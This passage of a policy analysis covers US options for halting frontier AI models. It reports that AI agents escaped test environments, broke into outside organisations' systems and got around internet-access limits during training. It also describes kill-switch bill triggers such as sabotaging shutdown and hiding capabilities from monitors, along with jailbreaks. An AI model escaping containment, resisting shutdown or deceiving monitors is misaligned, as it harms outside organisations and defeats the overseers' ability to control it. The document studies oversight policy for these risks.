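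That plan depends on China not responding, and China would probably merge its own labs or put more money into them. Forethought also doubts that American leaders would use the extra time to stop. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause while it was winning. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb when the United States was still years ahead in atomic weapons, which supports this doubt. Bureaucracy and the loss of staff that jhallard expects might slow a single project anyway. But such a slowdown comes at a random point and tends to shrink the lead that was supposed to make a deliberate pause possible.

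How someone weighs all this depends heavily on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from this below 10 percent and says that many others put it higher. Someone who thought it was 50 percent and expected regulation of private labs to fail could reasonably accept a greater risk of a coup to end the domestic race. They would still need a reason to believe the merged project would slow down.

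Forethought also suggests keeping several labs and requiring each to get approval from one central body before training a significantly more capable model. That body could refuse a training run without having to retain any researchers, and it would have no model of its own to protect. It would need staff who understood the technology well enough to know when to refuse, and the labs pay such people far more than a government agency can. Congress would also have to keep the body independent of the Pentagon, which wants the models, and of any public fund that profits from them.

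## How Washington responded to the AI incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) from two frontier labs broke into other organisations' computers. No US body had power over training runs at the time. In June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter halting two of its models because of a reported jailbreak, but no federal halt order is publicly known to have followed the break-ins. At least one of the models involved in the break-ins was on sale around the world, so officials could have sent its developer a similar letter.

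### Break-ins and voluntary pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during security tests, the news agency Anadolu reported at the time. Agents from both labs also reached government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed several US government sites. MeriTalk (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

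The labs themselves paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause most work in which its most capable models operate software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

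Unlike the June order, these pauses stopped some training, but the companies chose what to pause and when to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on its own judgement, and nobody outside the company is known to have helped decide the date.

### What the government did instead

Trump's executive order of 2 June was already in place when the labs disclosed the break-ins. The pre-release review it set up is voluntary, Buntz reports, so the government cannot use it to force a lab to stop. The incidents also exposed a gap in the review. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, tested GPT-5.6 before its general release on 9 July, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach 12 days later. The second model had not reached the release stage, so a pre-release review would have come too late.

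The White House accord of 29 September responds more directly to the incidents. The signatories promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. CNA reports that on 3 December they agreed to announce by the end of the year how their controls would "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also aim to have a board committee at each company meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor or a committee might persuade managers to stop a training run, but the accord gives officials no power to order them to stop one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

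The Super Intelligence Force was created on 4 October and has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due about the beginning of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, its charter covers whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, as well as the harm that excessive regulation might do. The force could recommend a power to halt models, but it cannot halt them itself. Some of its members have powers in their own departments, including Pete Hegseth, who used his against Anthropic.

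The Justice Department created a separate task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its functions include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation (National Law Review, 2026). None of these functions allows it to halt a model. Prosecutors could charge a lab or ask a court for an injunction under existing law, but the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention would count if a model broke into a company during a test that its developers had meant to contain. The memorandum mostly concerns foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI.

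The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. An investigation does not itself stop a product, but it can lead to an order that does. In 2021, an FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo-app maker, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. Such cases take months or years, and the FTC would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, not a danger to national security.

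Officials could also have learned more about the labs without halting their work. Two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, proposed using the Defense Production Act to survey frontier labs every quarter. The survey would cover models that the labs use only internally, which the voluntary review can miss. They also suggested that the president sponsor an agreement among the labs on when to withhold models with certain capabilities. Competitors who coordinate their releases risk breaking antitrust law, but the Act gives participants in such an agreement a defence. The administration did not order a halt, and it is not known to have adopted either proposal.

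### The reasons for restraint

Trump's main argument is still the race with China. "We're leading now over China and everyone else", he told technology executives in a September speech (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, puts more weight on the labs' responsibility. According to MeriTalk, he said on 17 October of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." By his account, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. He wants the government to know about each step the labs take without "holding people back". He is considering mandatory incident reporting but has not said he is considering mandatory stops.

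Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the Hugging Face breach was as alarming as it sounded. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he describes a system that received a task, carried it out and found security flaws along the way. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for broad access to AI rather than restrictions, so that every defender could use it.

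The administration's critics in Congress mostly object that its measures are not binding. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the task force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, points out that companies have no legal duty even to keep a working way to shut down their own systems.

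Clayton is right that a lab should be responsible for what its agents do. But car makers are responsible for defects in their cars, and the government can still order a recall. Holding a lab responsible afterward also does less good if the damage is too large for any company to pay for.

The argument that halts help China catch up is weaker against short halts than long ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work for weeks without obviously giving up the American lead, and June's halt lasted 18 days. The argument is more persuasive when it concerns precedent, because a government that could easily halt models might do so often, on weak evidence or for political reasons, and fear of that could slow investment even when no halt is in effect. That risk is a better reason to define the power carefully than to leave officials with an export statute poorly suited to the problem.

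### Why a jailbreak brought a halt and the break-ins did not

The amount of known harm cannot explain the difference. Amazon's test of Fable 5 in June did not break into any systems, while models entered other companies' systems in July.

Hostility to Anthropic is easier to test than the other explanations, because the company was involved in both the June order and the later break-ins. Its agents breached three organisations and sent false starts of visa applications to a federal department, yet the Commerce Department did not restrict its models again. A break-in would have given officials a better excuse to punish the company than a jailbreak. Hostility could still have contributed to the June order, since Anthropic had promised closer cooperation by the time of the later incidents. But the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI much alike after the break-ins, so whether it ordered a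 halt does not seem to have depended on which company was involved.

A lack of legal power is a good explanation for why the government did not halt OpenAI's unreleased model. The model had no foreign customers to cut off, and no statute clearly lets the government forbid an American company to test its own system. The explanation fails for GPT-5.6 Sol, which people abroad were using just as they had used Fable 5. A letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline could have done the same to GPT-5.6 Sol. But it would have been a poor remedy, because it would have taken the model away from customers while leaving OpenAI free to run the kind of test in which the breach occurred.

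The record suggests that officials worry more about hostile foreign users than about a model acting against its developer's wishes. The June order rested on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and the Justice Department's memorandum has the same emphasis, while the public accounts of the summer break-ins mention no foreign user. Or officials may worry equally about both and have a usable law for only the first.

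Timing may have mattered as well. In June, the government believed that anyone could already exploit Fable 5. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, the agents had already been stopped, so a halt could only have prevented future break-ins. By then, officials had also seen the first order draw complaints from allies and a lawsuit from a customer.

The labs' cooperation might also explain the restraint. In David Sacks's disputed account, Dario Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, whereas OpenAI was already working with Hugging Face to investigate the breach when it told the public. But OpenAI didn't announce its first training pause until four weeks after that disclosure, so the pause cannot explain why officials held back in July and early August unless they knew about it well before the public did.

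The evidence therefore counts against explanations based on harm or on the company alone. It does not show which of foreign access, timing and cooperation led to the June order, because June differed from the later months in all three and the government has issued only one order of this kind. A case in which a foreign intelligence service misused a model and the developer withdrew it at once would be more informative. An order in that case would suggest that cooperation had not been decisive. Officials could also settle part of the question by publishing the evidence for the June order.

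### Proposals for a power to stop a model

Two bills before Congress would replace this improvisation with an explicit power, and Anthropic supports a third approach. The three approaches differ most in whether the government acts before a release, after an incident, or on a prediction of harm.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How long the stop lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | An advanced model has not met the safety criteria | The Energy Department | Until the model meets them | Presumably the ordinary court review of agency decisions |
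| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred outside structured testing | The homeland security secretary | No limit in the bill | The secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Draft bill supported by Anthropic | A model risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage | Regulators | Presumably until the developer reduces the risk | Presumably the courts |

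#### Approval before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and keep advanced models off the market until they met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, as LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains.

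Under this bill, a model would stay off the market by default, so the government would not have to prove that it was dangerous. Fable 5 would have needed approval before its launch, which would have spared customers a sudden shutdown. The White House was already warning in 2025 that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill alone would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because a lab barred from deploying a model could still test it internally.

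#### A shutdown after an incident

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict, suspend or shut down their models. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to take any of these steps. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting some users or disabling one capability. The company would still operate the controls and would have to preserve the model's weights.

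Before giving an order, the secretary would have to find that one of four kinds of incident had occurred. In U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these are:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
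- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights.

A lab would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request would fail automatically if the secretary didn't answer within five days, so this stage could last at most a week. The order would stay in force during that time. The lab could also petition the appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Defying one for 18 days, the length of the June halt, could cost up to $360 million, a small sum for a company worth $900 billion. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

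Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors cited both the Hugging Face breach and the June export order as reasons for the bill. But the bill might not have applied to either. In the case of the export order, tricking a model into giving forbidden information does not cause any of the four incidents the bill covers. In the case of the breach, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that OpenAI's models were undergoing an evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the models entered another company's systems, because the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could avoid this dispute by ending the exemption whenever a model reaches an outsider's computers.

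The bill may also not cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers an expensive AI system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model earns nothing, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not cover the more capable of its two models.

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that budget cuts had reduced the agency's staff by about a third. Its remaining experts might have to decide within hours whether a model was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood an instruction.

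Thierer thinks it very unlikely that officials could use such a power quickly enough to solve this kind of problem. The bill partly supports his doubt, because it would give labs 15 days to report an incident. He also warns that companies would meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. That objection is somewhat persuasive against the duty to maintain a shutdown system, but less so against an emergency order, which would apply only once that system is needed.

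#### Blocking a predicted danger

The draft bill that Anthropic supports, as Ackerman describes it, fits the events of June better than the Kill Switch Act, because officials could act before an incident. Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed just as sharply about whether the jailbreak put more than 50 people at risk, but the bill would have given them a stated threshold to argue over, which the export order lacked.

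Blocking releases would not have stopped the tests in which the agents escaped. The power to block training, which Amodei suggested in November, would let the government act while a model was still inside the lab, but officials would have to judge a model that might not yet exist.

#### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Bernie Sanders told McQue he wants a ban on developing superintelligence. Representative Yassamin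 Ansari went further and called for a pause on advanced AI development as the first item on the Democratic agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The Kill Switch Act has a better chance than a general pause because it already has a Republican sponsor. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year. If the Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. According to National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach without a major AI incident, and the summer's break-ins were evidently not major enough.

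## When security favours intervention over forbearance

Whichever law officials use to stop a model, they have to decide whether stopping it is worth the cost. A simple comparison of expected costs is a reasonable place to start. On security grounds, a government should order a halt when

p × e × H > C + R

Here p is the chance of serious harm without the halt, e is the share of that harm the halt would prevent, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. C is the direct cost of the halt, such as lost sales and disruption to customers' work. R is the expected cost of the halt's side effects, including a rival's gain, abuse of the power and lost trust.

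The loss of trust caused by a halt can last longer than the halt. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) expects prudent buyers to respond to the June order by spreading their work across several suppliers and hesitating to build the best American models into critical operations.

### The test with numbers

All the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a released model creates a 2 percent chance of a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. A halt would prevent half of the expected damage, at a direct cost of $2 billion and with side effects worth $0.5 billion. The benefit is

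0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $1 billion

which is less than the $2.5 billion cost, so the government should leave the model alone. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent, the benefit rises to $5 billion and the government should halt the model. The answer changes at 5 percent, because 2.5 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.05.

The value of e depends heavily on what else attackers can use. If an equally capable model stays on the market, some of them will switch to it, and the halt will prevent less harm. With p at 10 percent and everything else unchanged:

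| Share of attackers who switch | e | Benefit of the halt | Cost of the halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Halt |
| Half | 25% | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Neither |
| Four in five | 10% | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Forbearance |

Officials should compare a halt with milder measures as well as with doing nothing. Suppose the developer could patch the model for $0.1 billion and prevent 40 percent of the expected damage, or $4 billion. The patch would have a net gain of $3.9 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the halt, so the halt would be the wrong choice even though it is better than doing nothing.

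### When nobody knows the odds

Officials will rarely know p. If they know only that it is between 1 and 20 percent, the benefit in the example is between $0.5 billion and $10 billion, and the formula does not settle whether to intervene. They can still use the evidence to judge whether p is above the break-even figure of 5 percent, which is easier than estimating it exactly. They can also order a short halt while they find out.

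Suppose p is either 1 percent or 9 percent, and officials think the two equally likely. The average is 5 percent, so a full halt is worth nothing on balance. But suppose tests could settle the question in a tenth of the time a full halt would last, and that costs and risks are spread evenly over that time. If p turns out to be 9 percent, officials continue the halt and gain $2 billion. If it turns out to be 1 percent, they lift the halt having lost $0.2 billion. The short halt is therefore worth (2 − 0.2) / 2 = $0.9 billion on average. (It is worth somewhat less if customers lose trust on the first day, as they probably would.)

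Economists call this gain "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, summarises the standard result: a firm should generally require more than a positive expected value before making an irreversible investment with uncertain payoffs. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible commitment of this kind, while selling access on the lab's own servers is much easier to reverse. Officials therefore have a stronger reason to insist on tests before a lab publishes weights than before it opens an online service.

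The same study cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that waiting counts as an option only if the losses are limited and a real decision comes later. An open-ended halt may meet neither condition, because the losses keep growing and nobody has to decide anything.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible each loss would be. He thinks governments could repair a failure in the monitoring of AI chips, but calls the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He recommends policies that cost relatively little now and keep a later halt possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a worldwide halt but accepts that there is too little political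 support for one, so it also asks governments to preserve the option. These arguments support tracking chips and monitoring data centres before any halt is ordered, but they don't show that a government should order one today.

Some people would go further and stop first whenever the danger is serious. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents this as the government's best case for the June order: officials prevent the export at once and judge the technical merits afterwards. This is sensible when a delay does little damage and the harm would be permanent. But with a large enough H, almost any halt passes the test. If someone values the loss of civilisation at $1,000 trillion, a halt in the example is justified when p is one in 200,000, a risk too small for anyone to distinguish from zero.

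Halting a lab can also lead to catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a developer who waits learns more about safety but may lose to one who doesn't. If a halt lets a less careful developer win, it makes catastrophe more likely. When the potential harm is enormous, officials therefore have to weigh the risk of disaster from halting against the risk from not halting, and they should ask for evidence of how a particular model would cause a disaster.

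### Five cases

#### A jailbreak of a released model

Maldonado proposes that when someone reports a jailbreak, officials give the developer the details in confidence and a deadline for a fix, as security researchers already do with ordinary software. The next steps, if needed, would be extra safeguards on the dangerous behaviour or access for vetted users only. Officials would withdraw the model only if those steps failed or they had credible evidence of a catastrophic risk. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar approach to cars. When the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their automatic steering in 2023, Tesla sent out a software update and the cars stayed on the road.

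David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak in June. If he is right, officials had reason to go further, but they could have first tried limiting access to vetted users, since that is how Mythos 5 eventually returned.

To justify withdrawing a model, officials need evidence that a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and that it works for more than one narrow task. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, because weaker models produced the same results. A jailbreak that unlocked everything the underlying model could do would have been a much better reason for a halt.

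The June order, as written, would also have prevented less harm than the shutdown it caused. As R Street Institute points out, the order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

The government may say that its best evidence is secret, such as a spy's report that a foreign service is already using the jailbreak. The claim could well be true, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a pretext. Public explanations may not help much either. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies couldn't use that explanation as a standard.

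Officials can usually let the developer and independent testers reproduce the jailbreak without revealing their sources. If the case depends on intelligence about who is using the jailbreak, a judge can read that evidence in private, and lawyers with security clearances can challenge it on the company's behalf. If officials won't show the evidence even to the judge and those lawyers, any order based on it should last no more than a few days.

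#### Stolen weights

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, taking the model away from customers prevents almost none of the harm. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Withdrawing the model might increase the harm, because defenders would lose a tool that the thief still had.

The government's least intrusive adequate response is to order the lab to close the breach. The lab would disconnect the affected machines, preserve its records and help the government warn the operators of systems that the stolen model could be used to attack. Officials would need evidence of which files left the lab and whether the intruder still had access. Some of this work should be done before any theft. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers of advanced models should have to meet strong security standards,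 test their own defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

If an intruder still has access to a lab's systems, a halt on training makes more sense, because the intruder could steal the next model too. Officials could order the lab to stop training on the affected machines until it had secured them. They would not need to stop its sales or take over the company.

#### Agents that escape a test

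When agents break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the immediate danger comes from the test, so officials should stop tests of that kind. They could order the lab to shut down the agents, keep the logs and run no similar test until outside experts have checked the new barriers. The public version of the model could stay on sale unless it has behaved the same way for customers.

Officials need to know which lab the agents came from and whether any are still running. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Stopping the model may not be enough, because other software may still carry out the model's earlier instructions. Different companies may control the model, the program that directs it and the servers both run on, so Perez would let the responsible agency send emergency orders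 to cloud companies as well as developers.

A careless stop can also do damage. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec responded to a fire on a parked oil train by shutting down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. An AI agent that stops halfway through changing a hospital's records could likewise leave them in a dangerous state. The order should therefore allow for work in progress, and labs need to plan for a shutdown before they run the test.

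Officials can act before they have a full explanation. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. Repeated failures are evidence about p even when nobody understands them, so several escapes within a few months are a better basis for an order than a single escape.

#### A lab close to automating its own research

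If a lab is about to hand its research over to AI systems, the harm may be permanent and nobody can measure p. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a lab and distinguishes the danger of operating a model from the danger of building a stronger one. A training ban removes the danger of building while it lasts, but the danger of operating the existing model continues every month. Officials who are worried about the model the lab already uses internally have to restrict that use as well.

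A pause also makes later models safer only if somebody uses the time to learn how to make them safer. In Gan's scenario, a lab would take 18 months at full speed and must finish within 30 so that a rival does not overtake it. It must also keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at or below a cap. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap. Even if the lab put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to bring the risk down to the cap. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, that minimum would rise to 34.4 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

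Those figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, so officials can't use the model to decide how long a pause should last. It does show that they should care what the lab does during one. If the lab uses the freed chips only to serve more customers, it learns little that would make its next AI system safer.

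The least intrusive adequate measure here is a checkpoint. The lab could keep selling its existing models, but independent testers would have to examine any new model before it took over development of the next one. Officials would need evidence, beyond a chief executive's prediction, of how much research the AI does without people, whether staff can still check its work, and whether it hides abilities or resists correction.

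The strongest objection is that a checkpoint at one lab would help its rivals. As with any halt, e would be close to zero unless the checkpoint bound every American lab nearly as advanced. No American rule would bind China. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the United States could hold a checkpoint of two or three months without losing its lead, but it would need an agreement with China to halt for two years.

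A lab may also lose less progress from a delay than it seems, because its supply of chips keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year. A lab that started a year late could follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. It would still be a year late, so the extra computing power makes a pause more productive but doesn't protect the lead.

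#### A lab that refuses military terms

When a lab refuses the Pentagon's terms, officials fear that the armed forces will have to do without a useful model or will lose it at a bad moment. Halting the model would take it away from everyone, including the armed forces. So e is at most zero, and so is the left side of the test, however large p and H are. Any drawback is therefore a reason not to order the halt.

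The threat of a halt might persuade the lab to sign, but the benefit would come from the lab giving in, not from stopping the model. Officials would be using a power meant for dangerous models to win a contract dispute, and other labs would all learn that they could face the same treatment.

The least intrusive adequate step is to buy from another supplier or negotiate terms that guarantee continuity. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system American personnel depend on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. To demand such terms, officials need evidence that the model matters to a mission and that the supplier could interfere with the model. To compel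 supply, they would also need to show that no other supplier would be adequate. Just Security observes that a week after the memorandum, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments that relied on its models.

The dispute also shows how officials could selectively use a power to halt AI labs. R Street Institute warns that an order like the one in June becomes a standing tool against any inconvenient company, and notes that the government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone although the same jailbreak worked on it. Even if hostility played no part in the June order, a lab quarrelling with one department now has to consider whether another might act against it.

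Limiting the grounds for a halt would help. Amodei would let the government block a model only if independent tests found unacceptable risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that worsens the other three. Refusing a contract would not qualify. Anthropic benefits from this limit, but accepting it would not weaken national security, since a halt would not have given the Pentagon a model.

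### Safeguards for a justified halt

Critics of the June order have proposed rules that would make the next one easier to check. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model, and to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Writing down the harm, the evidence and the milder measures they rejected would make officials consider most of the terms in the test. But requiring "ongoing" harm is too strict, because it would rule out halting a model that was about to help someone release a pathogen. Perez's standard of serious, imminent harm is better. Written findings can also become a formality. Hegseth's disputed determination against Anthropic in March included a finding about milder measures.

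Somebody outside the department that wants the halt should therefore test the claim. The Atlantic Council would let export officials restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. This would be an improvement, but CAISI is underfunded, has no confirmed director and answers to the same commerce secretary as the export bureau. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers authorised and inspected by the government. Private testers would be more independent of the secretary, though perhaps less so of the labs if the labs paid them. In an emergency, officials may have to act before anyone finishes testing, and whether the order continues should then depend on the results.

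An expiry date would ensure that this decision is made. The Atlantic Council suggests 30 days, with renewal only on new evidence, while the Clean Air Act already lets environmental regulators issue some emergency orders for up to 60 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 18-day halt in June, but a fixed end date would have weakened the government's bargaining position. Expiry suits an emergency order based on uncertain evidence, but is less suitable once the danger is established, because a lab could wait for the order to lapse. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and regulators let the aircraft fly again after 20 months, once they had approved the repairs. A longer halt on a model should work the same way and state at the outset what the lab has to fix and who will check it.

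Courts can block an order that is far too broad, but that may not settle the matter. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction. Judges are also badly placed to decide whether p is 3 percent or 8 percent. They can check whether the evidence supports the finding, whether officials considered milder measures, and whether officials have reissued an old order under a new name. Judges would have to rule within days for their review to matter in a case like June's. The order should normally stay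 in force until they rule, since wrongly lifting a halt could do permanent harm.

Equal treatment is the best protection against selective use, and it also makes halts more effective. Suppose that, in the earlier hypothetical of a model with a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion attack, four in five attackers would switch to a second lab's equally capable model. Halting only one model would bring a benefit of $1 billion at a cost of $2.5 billion. If each halt costs $2 billion directly and the side effects stay the same, halting both would bring $5 billion at a cost of $4.5 billion. So officials should halt both models or neither. With three such models, halting them all would cost $6.5 billion, which is more than the benefit, so officials should leave all three on sale.

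A rule of equal treatment would require officials to test comparable models before a halt, or soon afterwards in an emergency, and to explain any difference in treatment. The rule can't cover every model, because some are Chinese and others have public weights. Maldonado would therefore require officials to show that a capability is not already available from such models before they restrict an American model that has it. Otherwise, users may move to systems that no American authority can repair, monitor or switch off.
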